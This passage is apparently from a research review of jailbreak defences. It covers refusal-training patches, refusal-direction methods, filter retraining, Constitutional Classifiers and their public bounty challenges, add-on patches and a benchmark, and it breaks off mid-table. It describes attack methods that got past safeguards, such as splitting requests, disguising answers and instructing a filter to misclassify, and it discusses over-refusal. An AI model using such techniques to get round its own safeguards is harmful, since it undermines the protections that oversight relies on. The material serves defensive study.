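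This is unusually direct evidence that a patch can raise risk elsewhere, but it is weak. Kim and colleagues describe most of the changes on untrained endings as marginal. With 210 questions, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so small increases could be chance. They report no repeat runs, though results may differ between runs, as the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) indicates. They also had no control model fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless text. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless, so the patch's refusal examples may not have caused the increase.

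The scoring was also strict, because any answer that a judge model rated above 0 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 counted as a successful attack, although the judge's instructions describe scores up to 0.2 as harmless. In the comparison of unpatched models, raising the threshold to 0.5 cut the success rate from 38% to 25% for incomplete prompts and from 26% to 14% for complete ones. The gap between the two kinds of prompt looks real because it remains at the higher threshold, but Kim and colleagues do not report the same check for the patch.

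For Llama, the gap also depended on whether the prompt included the formatting that normally marks the turns of a chat. Without it, incomplete prompts succeeded 58% of the time and complete ones 33%. With it, the figures were 18% and 17%. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the formatting out, but a user of a chat website usually can't.

### Fifteen plain requests

AttentionSwitch leaves a model's weights unchanged and turns the output of selected attention heads up or down. It resembles ASGuard, the tense patch that Park and colleagues built, but ASGuard picks the heads first and gives them fixed multipliers. AttentionSwitch learns which heads to use and how to scale them at the same time, and each multiplier depends on the prompt:

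new output = α × old output

A small learned function calculates α, a number between 1/5 and 5, for each selected head at each position in the prompt. By default, the method scales a fifth of the heads.

Obidov and colleagues trained their safety patch on 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples. In the main experiment, the harmful examples were five plain requests, five human-written jailbreaks and five requests with optimised strings attached. The patched models rejected an average of 96.58% of 2,115 harmful test prompts, up from about 71% without the patch. When all 15 harmful examples were plain requests, the average was 96.44%.

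The test prompts came from nine attack methods, but six of these search for strings of characters in related ways, and another is just the unmodified request. The table therefore shows one method from each of three families, with success rates averaged over the five models. The over-refusal figures come from harmless prompts that sound alarming.

| Harmful training examples | Human-written jailbreaks | Optimised strings | Attacker-model rewrites | Over-refusal |
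|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 43% | 30% | 51% | 9% |
| Plain requests only | 6% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 1% | 2% | 2% | 11% |
| Optimised strings only | 6% | 2% | 8% | 11% |
| Five of each | 11% | 2% | 8% | 10% |

Training on plain requests cut the success of human-written jailbreaks from 43% to 6%, even though the model had seen no jailbreak in training. Training on the mixed set reduced their success less, despite including five of them. With so few examples, the differences between the patched rows may depend on which prompts the researchers picked, but every patched row is far below the unpatched one.

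Standard fine-tuning of all the weights on the same mixed examples also produced a 96% rejection rate, but the resulting models gave helpful answers to only 25% of ordinary requests.

The protection was weaker against adaptive attacks. Obidov and colleagues took models patched with plain requests and ran two automated attacks directly against them. One attack searched for strings, and the other rewrote prompts after each refusal. These attacks succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 5% for ready-made prompts from the same two methods. The patch still helped, since the attacks succeeded 41% of the time on unpatched models. On the patched DeepSeek model, however, they succeeded 28% of the time.

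### A shared signal for refusal

One explanation for this kind of generalisation is that different jailbreaks interfere with the same signal inside the model. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues traced this signal to a single refusal direction in the activations. Adding it makes a model refuse even harmless requests, according to a summary by MATS, an AI safety research programme. Researchers estimate the direction at each layer of the model by subtraction:

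*r* = (average activations on harmful requests) − (average activations on harmless requests)

Yu and colleagues examined how four kinds of attack affected this signal in three models. Successful attacks shifted the activations towards the harmless side, far more than expected from a comparison with random directions. When the researchers left the attacks in place but reset the signal to its average value for the undisguised requests, nearly all the attacks stopped working. This is better evidence than the shift alone, because it shows that the attacks depended on suppressing the signal.

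Other studies are consistent with this. Jain and colleagues reported in 2024 that safety training separates harmful from harmless prompts inside a model, and that jailbreaks produce activations closer to those of harmless prompts. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery used one class of jailbreak to calculate a correction to a model's activations, and found that it also weakened classes with quite different wording. Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a refusal direction calculated from English prompts works almost perfectly in other languages. This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation of why refusal training carries over between languages.

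A patch that strengthens a shared refusal signal should help against every attack that tries to suppress it. But relying on a shared signal also creates a single point of failure that attackers can target. One direction can have a large effect on refusal without accounting for every refusal, since other directions may also contribute.

### Learning to refuse without the usual signal

Yu and colleagues used this weakness in training. Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is removed from its activations. This trains the model to rely on other signals that a request is harmful. Because training keeps changing the model, ReFAT recalculates the direction every four steps. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

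The training set had 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless conversations and 150 harmless questions that sound risky. As a control, Yu and colleagues trained the same models on the same data without removing the signal. Each cell below shows the success rate of optimised strings first, then that of rewrites by an attacker model.

| Model | No added training | Refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
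| Llama 3 8B | 27%, 30% | 28%, 29% | 13%, 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 64%, 70% | 58%, 43% | 17%, 22% |
| Gemma 7B | 61%, 38% | 55%, 30% | 12%, 9% |

The control barely improved Llama's robustness, and optimised strings remained nearly as effective as before on the other two models. ReFAT did much better with the same examples, so the improvement came from its training method. ReFAT caused little additional over-refusal. Mistral answered 88% of the risky-sounding harmless questions after either kind of training, down from 92%.

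Human-written jailbreaks were much easier to stop than automated attacks. On Mistral, refusal training alone cut their success from 73% to 15%, and ReFAT cut it to 6.5%. On Gemma, both kinds of training cut it from 26% to 10%. The human-written jailbreaks were fixed templates, while the automated attacks searched for prompts that worked on the particular model.

The control also helps to interpret transfer between attack families. R2D2, the method behind the research model that failed against past-tense questions, trains on optimised strings. It cut the success rate of human-written jailbreaks on Mistral to 19%, but plain refusal training cut it to 15% without any such strings. Without this control, researchers could easily credit the attack examples for protection that came from refusal training.

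The automated searches adapted to each patched model, but they used their default settings, and nobody designed a new attack around ReFAT. Many of the strings that still worked on Llama pushed it into another language or into colloquial English. Yu and colleagues attribute this to calculating the refusal direction from standard English instructions, and recommend using more varied ones. This is compatible with the finding that languages share a refusal direction, because a model may use the same signal in Italian as in English but detect harm less reliably in Italian.

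### Answering the disguise like the plain request

Consistency training uses a model's answer to one prompt to teach it how to answer another. Han and colleagues begin with two copies of a model. The teacher, which stays fixed, sees a plain harmful request that it already refuses. The student sees the same request inside a role-play jailbreak and writes an answer. For each word or word fragment *y* in that answer, training compares the probabilities that the two copies give it:

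log P_student(*y* | jailbreak, answer so far) − log P_teacher(*y* | plain request, answer so far)

A high value means that the teacher would be unlikely to generate the student's output, and training makes that output less likely. In an older version of consistency training, the teacher generates its answers in advance and the student learns to copy them. The newer method corrects the student's own answers, including new mistakes that appear during training.

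Both versions were trained on 100 jailbreaks and tested on about 100 more built on different harmful requests. These static attacks had succeeded on 32% to 38% of requests to the unpatched models. The older version cut that rate to between 0% and 4% and the newer one to between 0% and 1%, so the two performed similarly on these attacks.

The patched models differed in how well they resisted an adaptive attacker. Han and colleagues trained a small language model to write jailbreaks against each patched model, with 15 requests for practice and 83 others for testing. The attacker had eight sessions per request, with up to five attempts in each. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked.

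| Model | No patch | Copying fixed answers | Correcting its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 95% | 17% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% |

A result of 0% on 83 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The attacker started from examples of role-play jailbreaks, so it mostly explored the family used to train the patch. The experiment is good evidence that a patch can stop variants, including new ones written against it, but it doesn't show that the patch protects against other families.

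Some of the protection made the models much worse at mathematics. Copying fixed answers lowered gpt-oss-20b's score on a mathematics test from 91% to 7%, which makes its perfect defence much less impressive. The newer method left that model at 88% but cut Qwen3 8B's score from 81% to 59%, which is more than the minimal degradation described in the study's title.

### Learning the cue instead of the harm

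Kim and colleagues attribute the failure of their patch to shortcut learning, meaning reliance on a surface cue. One of the trained endings was distinctive, and the model learned to refuse it. Another is common in harmless writing, so it was a poor sign of an attack, and the patch barely changed how the model responded to it. This explanation fits the results, but the study did not test it, for example by making the common ending rarer in the training data.

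Shortcut learning may not be the whole explanation. The patched Llama improved more on complete requests than on the incomplete ones it had trained on. It seems to have become better at refusing harmful topics but still had trouble stopping mid-sentence. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text made up of finished sentences, and 1,000 examples may be too few to override that training.

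The wording of the refusals may matter too. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a small model, OLMo 2 1B, and found that refusals with repetitive openings concentrate the refusal signal in a few directions. More varied openings can spread it out. Labunets measures the spread with stable rank:

stable rank = (sum of all squared strengths) ÷ (largest squared strength)

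The strengths are the singular values of a matrix, which measure how much it stretches space along different directions. A matrix dominated by one direction has a stable rank near 1, while one with ten equally strong directions and no others has a stable rank of 10. In the experiments, more varied openings made refusal harder to remove by erasing directions.

The past-tense patch used the same refusal every time, so it may have produced this kind of concentrated signal. Varying the refusals would be an easy improvement to try. But Labunets tested attackers who can edit a model's activations, so those results don't show that varied refusals would also stop more jailbreaks written as ordinary prompts.

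### Distance from the training examples

Attack families are categories that people have devised, and a model may represent prompts from two families as near neighbours. Paul Wang (2026), in *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*, proposes measuring how far a patch reaches in the model's own terms. His design has four steps:

1. Choose 47 jailbreak prompts that have many close neighbours in WildJailbreak, a collection of more than 80,000 examples.
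2. Fine-tune a model to refuse those 47 prompts.
3. Choose 2,999 other prompts at varied distances from them. The distance comes from the model's embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each prompt, after a step that reduces how many numbers there are.
4. Have another model judge whether the patched model refuses each prompt, and compare refusal with distance.

Wang applies the design to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. If a model had only memorised the patch's examples, refusals would increase only very close to the 47 prompts, whereas if it had learned a general rule, they would increase everywhere. If refusals fell below their original level at some distance from the prompts, the patch would have made the model more vulnerable there. The design could therefore test for the side effect that Kim and colleagues reported, using far more prompts than they did.

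The amount that refusal spreads after fine-tuning on jailbreaks appears to vary with this distance. That supports Andriushchenko and Flammarion's suggestion that what counts as a similar request depends on the model's representations. If so, developers would do better to choose training examples that cover the range of likely attacks than to collect hundreds of near-copies of the latest one.

A prompt far from the training examples may also be unusually long, confusing or easy to refuse, so the relevant measure is how much the refusal rate on the same prompts changes after the patch. Distances also depend on the embeddings and on how the researcher simplifies them, so the same distance may mean different things in two models.

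### Why the results differ

Whether the training builds on a model's existing refusals seems to matter most. AttentionSwitch and consistency training teach a model to extend a refusal it already gives. Obidov and colleagues took their refusal texts from each model's own behaviour. Kim and colleagues instead imposed a standard refusal at a point where models rarely refuse. They think this is why training backfired on Qwen, which tends to reinterpret a harmful request safely rather than decline it.

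It is less clear whether varying the attacks in the training data helps. Training on fifteen plain requests worked about as well as training on a mixture of three attack families, so a patch doesn't always need examples of many attacks. Including harmless examples may matter more. AttentionSwitch and ReFAT used as many harmless examples as harmful ones, or slightly more, whereas Kim and colleagues describe only harmful prompts in their training set. Without harmless unfinished sentences for comparison, training did little to make the model respond to anything but a prompt's ending.

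The patch that did worst was tested only on static attacks, so differences in the tests don't explain the disagreement. They do affect how much confidence the successes deserve. Adaptive attacks roughly tripled the attack success rate against AttentionSwitch and exposed weaknesses in the older form of consistency training that static prompts had missed. The three successful methods were also tested on complete prompts that disguised a harmful request or added a string to one. None was tested on the unfinished prompts that defeated the patch on Llama, where the difficulty is getting the model to stop.

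## Retraining a filter after each new jailbreak

Training a model to refuse can damage its other abilities, as when consistency training made some models worse at mathematics. Retraining a separate input filter leaves the model unchanged and is usually quicker. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and adapt the filter as soon as each one appears, because attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. The paper introduced a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to measure how well such a patch blocks attacks it was not trained on.

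### A thousand imitations of each attack

The benchmark uses six attack strategies. In one, a second model keeps rewriting a request until one version works. The others hide the request inside a writing or programming task, get the model to change its rules, fill the prompt with examples of a model misbehaving, build up to the request over several turns, or encode the request. Each strategy also has a variant that the defender doesn't see, such as a different encoding.

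Peng and colleagues attacked GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each protected by Llama Guard 2, an open filter from Meta. They used 100 harmful requests to produce attacks for training, another 100 to test the known strategies and a further 100 to test the variants.

One example of an attack is too little to train on, so another language model writes imitations of it. Given the observed jailbreak and a different harmful request, this model summarises how the jailbreak works, then applies the same trick to the new request. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 imitations per strategy this way. Many lost the intent of the original request. One turned a request for help with building a bomb into a request for a device to warn the neighbours of an emergency.

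They compared five ways of using the attacks and imitations.

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned filter | Trains Llama Guard further on the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts |
| Pattern-matching rules | Has a language model write text patterns that match the attacks but no known harmless prompt |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on embeddings of the prompts |
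| Examples for the filter | Shows Llama Guard the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt |
| Defensive suffix | Adds text to the user's prompt that is meant to neutralise the attack |

Fine-tuned using one example of each strategy, the filter cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on the variants. For every 1,000 attacks of each kind that had succeeded before, about 4 using the known strategies and about 64 using variants still worked.

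The pattern-matching rules also cut the success of known attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on variants, even though the model that wrote them was told to cover similar jailbreaks. Malware signatures have the same weakness, and so did the embedding classifier. Showing the filter examples held up better against variants, and the defensive suffix sometimes worked better on variants than on the original attacks.

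The imitations account for much of the fine-tuned filter's success. When Peng and colleagues trained it only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over known strategies and variants. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, the figure fell to about 1.3%. Imitations helped the rules and the embedding classifier less, roughly halving the success rate of attacks against them. Using the strongest imitator instead of the weakest also lowered attack success against the fine-tuned filter by about 40%, but some stronger imitators did worse than weaker ones.

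### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts, by margins that Peng and colleagues consider acceptable. The fine-tuned filter added very few refusals. However, the test prompts and the harmless training prompts both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have done well partly because it had learned what WildChat prompts look like.

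WildChat also excluded inappropriate content, so the test probably contained few harmless prompts that sound alarming. As with the past-tense patch, there is no separate figure for harmless prompts that share an attack's form, such as a request for help finishing a real computer program.

### What the benchmark assumes about attackers

Peng and colleagues chose the variants themselves, and some are close to the original. For instance, one strategy fills a prompt with examples, and its variant uses more of them. Every strategy in the test had an example in the training data, so the 15-fold reduction doesn't measure how well the filters block unseen attack families. Nobody designed attacks against the retrained filters, either. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the method works may find ways to exploit it, and adaptive attacks have since beaten other filters that did well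 on static tests.

A filter built from a language model can itself be attacked. Llama Guard initially caught every attack that filled the prompt with examples, but Peng and colleagues got these attacks through by adding instructions for how the filter should classify them.

The method also assumes that developers notice successful jailbreaks. In the benchmark, the system can't check an answer before the user sees it, but somebody can recognise a harmful answer afterwards. The time developers take to notice a jailbreak can matter more than the time they take to retrain the filter. If a jailbreak produces 50 harmful answers a day, and the developer takes 20 days to notice it and 2 days to retrain, attackers get 1,100 harmful answers. Halving the retraining time would prevent 50 of them, while halving the time to notice would prevent 500.

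Peng and colleagues expect their approach to work best when an attacker needs to use a jailbroken model for a long time. They expect it to be inadequate when one answer can cause serious harm, since even a fast response would come too late. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts serious cyberattacks in the first group, because they take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If every exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker would have to do far more work. OpenAI therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any request in a field.

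### Filters trained on a description of forbidden content

Anthropic designed a different kind of filter to stop universal jailbreaks, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The developers start from a written list of permitted and restricted content, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content includes ways to obtain controlled chemicals. To cover a new danger, developers add it to the list without waiting for an attack.

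A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The researchers then translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and an automated attacker adds more. The filters therefore learn from attack patterns as well as content, so this method differs from Peng and colleagues' in emphasis. But the training data also includes altered versions of harmless examples, which makes a disguise a less reliable sign that an example is harmful.

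One filter checks the user's prompt. Another checks the model's answer as it appears and cuts the answer off once the estimated chance of harm gets too high. The second filter can catch a harmful answer even if the prompt looked innocent. It also removes a limitation of RapidResponseBench, in which defenders can judge answers only after users have received them.

Anthropic first tested a prototype filter by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site, far too much for a public product.

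The two most common methods in the best reports exploited the scoring. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that earned points for loosely related details. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the scoring was the weakest part of the test. The scoring also makes partial successes hard to interpret, since a high score didn't always mean a useful answer.

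An updated version refused far fewer harmless requests. In automated tests about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The tests included kinds of disguise absent from the training data, so they are better evidence about unseen attacks than Peng and colleagues' variants. But the tests were static, and the researchers used their jailbreak dataset to choose the filters' thresholds, which may have made the result look slightly better.

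The update raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 more refusals, too few to rule out chance. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

### Seven days of public attacks

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by these filters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days. Four entrants succeeded in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

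The successful methods included encodings, role-play, replacing suspicious words and prompt injection. All are familiar types of attack, and the filters' training had included examples written in the style of known jailbreaks. Training on a description of the forbidden content evidently did not teach the filters to recognise it in every form. Attackers could get past the filter on the answers by getting the model to disguise its words.

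Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout the week so that participants could keep working on the same target. In normal use, it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly set off the filters, and retrained the filters after the first success. The challenge therefore shows that people could break a fixed version of the filters, but it is weaker evidence about a system that changes in response to attacks. Participants also had an automatic grader to tell them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out.

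Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks. He argued that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions still reveals a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues defend their focus by arguing that making a weapon takes many steps and that a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of a full answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6% (0.6^10). This is a useful reason to value partial protection, but in practice the steps are not independent or equally difficult. An attacker may also already know some of them or find them elsewhere, in which case a partial jailbreak could be enough.

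### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) looked for attacks that still got past the older design and found two kinds. One splits a harmful request into pieces that each look harmless, and the other has the model disguise its answer. Both work because one filter checks only the prompt and the other checks only the answer.

Some of these attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of the questions in a difficult science test correctly, but only 32% and 49% under two attacks that combined splitting with disguised answers. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce performance less.

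Their answer was to have one filter read the prompt and the answer together. This caught more attacks but cost 50% more to run, so they looked for ways to save computing. In the final system, a very small classifier called a linear probe monitors the activations that the model computes anyway. When the probe finds an exchange suspicious, which happens about 5.5% of the time, a larger filter examines it too. The system then combines their scores:

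final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score

Combining a filter that reads the text with a check on the model's activations works better than using either alone, partly because the two tend to make different mistakes. An attack that hides harmful meaning from the text filter may still leave traces of it in the activations.

Cunningham and colleagues again paid people to attack each version. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

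| System | Computing cost, relative to older filters | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter for prompt and answer | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then larger one | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger filter | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are the clearest improvement. The gain in robustness is less certain because people found so few vulnerabilities. They found about a quarter as many per attempt in the final system as in the older pair, but if the final system were only as robust as that pair, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 15% of the time. That calculation treats attempts as independent, which they are not, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

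Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Their own comparison also includes the older filters, which had a rate of 0.073%. That is a fairer baseline, and the improvement over it is modest.

No participant found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the version with a small and a larger filter either, but outside experts later found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty programme can therefore miss attacks that more skilled or better-equipped people would find.

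### How long experts need

Another way to measure a safeguard is to time how long an expert takes to find a jailbreak, which reflects adaptive attacks better than a static test does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. techUK, a trade association, notes in its summary of the report that protection varied substantially between developers and kinds of misuse, so the 40-fold figure does not describe the whole industry.

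Anthropic's bounty programmes recorded longer times than AISI's tests. Cunningham and colleagues report that four universal jailbreaks for the older filters took an average of 27 hours to find, by the participants' own estimates. The only universal jailbreak found for the single combined filter took 100 hours. The one high-risk vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours and was not universal. AISI's testers may have had different skills, tools and access, so the difference in hours does not show which safeguards are stronger.

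These times also exclude the participants who failed. Participants spent about 1,736 hours in total on the final system, and only one found a high-risk vulnerability, so an attacker who hires one expert can't count on success after 30 hours.

A criminal group or a government can still put in several hours of expert work, and if the person who finds the jailbreak shares it, others can use it without repeating that work. Retraining the filter can make attackers repeat the work, but only if the patch covers close variants. If a small change gets the old jailbreak past the retrained filter, the next success may again take minutes.

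### Claims against two flagship models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. The researcher Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have bypassed its safeguards using several AI agents. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that the claim covered harmful content about cybersecurity and chemistry. The security expert Bruce Schneier treated a bypass as established in the title of his post, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic denied the bypass, saying the demonstration did not get past the model's safety classifiers.

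Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a jailbreak. A user might get an answer that the model should have refused, but not the most dangerous material, which the classifiers are meant to block.

On June 12, after learning of the report from Amazon researchers, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

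The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the method got past the company's safeguards but disputes that it was dangerous. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who said the company was not paying her. She called the behaviour "the model working as intended" in an interview with *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2026).

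Anthropic explains that it had set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past this safety margin reaches only low-risk material. If that is right, counting every bypass as a failure exaggerates the danger. But the margin works by refusing harmless requests, which makes the model less useful.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier against the reported method. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that access returned on July 1, less than three weeks after the suspension. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported method over 99% of the time, but gives no figure for variants. It also says the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, without saying how much more often. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, expected the change to make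 the model harder to use for defending computer systems.

Results from 0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty for jailbreaks, suggest that Anthropic's models became harder to break with known methods. Out of its existing catalogue, 130 jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5 before the suspension cut that test short. The test was static, so some of the drop may only reflect patches for methods already in circulation.

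According to OpenAI's system card, as reported by the security company Penligent, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks, some within hours, in every round of official testing before GPT-5.6 launched in July. OpenAI mitigated the attacks AISI found, and says it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them.

OpenAI also made its filters stricter. It says those on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as before. A universal jailbreak could still get past all of them. OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter filters can interfere with harmless work, and lets users whose prompts are blocked try again with a less capable model.

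## Small add-on patches and the harmless prompts around them

Developers can also change a model's own behaviour without retraining all of it, by attaching a small, separately trained patch. These patches are quick to distribute and easy to remove, so they are useful between model releases, particularly when customers run their own copies. But they can make a model refuse harmless prompts, and the usual tests may not show this.

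### How an add-on changes a model

A common add-on is a LoRA module (short for "low-rank adaptation"). It leaves each weight matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, which the developer trains:

new weights = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 8, *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, so together they contain only 65,536 numbers.

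A learned prefix is smaller still. A language model turns each word fragment of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. The developer places extra lists in front of every prompt and trains only those. They act like a hidden instruction but need not match real words. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) used prefixes of 50 lists, which add 0.003% to the size of Llama 2 7B. The patch takes up less than 5 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the model.

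The simplest form of activation steering adds the refusal direction to the model's activations while it runs:

new activations = old activations + α × refusal direction

The developer can make the patch stronger or weaker at any time by changing α.

### Tests on other attacks

Arif and colleagues tested their prefixes on three open models that they had first fine-tuned to comply with almost anything. They trained each prefix to imitate a safer model's refusals, then to make those refusals more likely than the original harmful answers. With the prefixes, the success rate of 320 harmful requests fell from 68–70% to 0%. A short written safety instruction reduced it only to 28–57%.

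The same prefixes also reduced the success rate of human-written jailbreaks, optimised strings and rewrites by an attacker model from 100% to 0%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unpatched models had so few defences that even weak attacks could succeed, and the attacker model had only five tries per request. Arif and colleagues also don't report how often these patched models refused harmless prompts.

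In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA modules for ordinary chat models on about 4,000 jailbreaks of 15 types, each paired with a safe response. They tested the patched models on three other collections of attacks and compared LoRA with fine-tuning all the weights on the same data. The table shows results on WildJailbreak, the collection on which the LoRA patches did worst, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. Each cell gives the figures for no patch, fine-tuning all the weights, and LoRA, in that order.

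| Model | Attack success | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40%, 0%, 8% | 70, 67, 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18%, 0%, 0.5% | 54, 9, 53 |
| Mistral 7B | 57%, 0%, 7% | 57, 6, 53 |

On the other two collections, LoRA cut attack success to about 1% or less. Fine-tuning all the weights stopped almost every attack but left two of the models with MMLU scores far below the 25% expected from guessing. Mou and colleagues found that these models also often refused harmless instructions.

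They attribute LoRA's advantage to geometry. The directions that a LoRA patch responds to most strongly hardly overlap with those that matter most to the original weights, so the patch should interfere little with other abilities. The measurements fit this explanation but don't establish it, because a few random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would also hardly overlap.

Some types of attack may appear in both training and testing, although Mou and colleagues describe the test attacks as unseen. The training jailbreaks came from online sources, and one of the test collections uses well-known tricks. The attacks were also static, and the researchers did not test separately for over-refusal.

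Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, found that LoRA modules and steering vectors trained on jailbreak examples generalised poorly to unseen jailbreaks, though they give no figures. They then trained add-ons on stories and advice conversations in which an AI follows written principles, and subtracted the effect of similar add-ons trained on documents without moral content. On a small Qwen model, this increased the failure rate of multi-turn attacks by about 30 percentage points, although the training data contained no harmful requests. The add-ons also kept working when a long harmless text preceded the attack, whereas safety instructions in the system prompt stopped helping.

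With the patch, the model refused 10 to 18 percentage points more of the harmless prompts that sound alarming, while its scores in general knowledge and mathematics barely changed.

### Testing the prompts around a failure

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures whether a patch affects the harmless prompts most similar to the failure it is meant to fix, which a general test of over-refusal doesn't show. The researchers put 15,314 harmful prompts to eight open models and used a classifier called WildGuard to pick out 6,380 harmful answers. Another model ranked these by harmfulness. The researchers then read the top 200 for each model and kept 50, for a total of 400 confirmed failures. Starting from real failures matters because a patch can't fix a prompt the model already refuses.

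For each failure, a language model wrote 29 similar prompts. Nineteen are harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations and seven versions with changes to punctuation, capitals, spelling or grammar. The other ten are harmless, with five that share the original's structure and five that reuse its harmful words. If the original asked how to poison a neighbour's dog, a prompt with the same structure might ask how to train a neighbour's dog, and one with the same words might ask which garden plants poison dogs.

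Canesse and colleagues use two scores, both averaged over a model's 50 failures:

harmful neighbour correction score = 100 × (refusals of the original and its variants) / 20

benign neighbour preservation score = 100 × (harmless neighbours not refused) / 10

A model that refused everything would get 100 on the first score and 0 on the second. The second counts any reply that isn't a refusal, so it doesn't measure whether the answer was correct or useful.

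### Four ways of steering

The researchers compared four steering methods, which differ in how they decide when to push the model towards refusal.

- *AST* adds the same push to every prompt.
- *CAST* adds that push only when the activations match a pattern learned from harmful prompts.
- *AdaSteer* calculates a separate strength for each prompt, and adds a second push that counteracts refusal when the prompt looks harmless.
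- *AlphaSteer* calculates the push by multiplying the activations by a trained matrix. Training constrains the matrix to produce almost nothing for typical harmless prompts.

Each cell in the table shows the score for harmful variants, then the score for harmless neighbours. Higher is better for both.

| Model | No patch | AST | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
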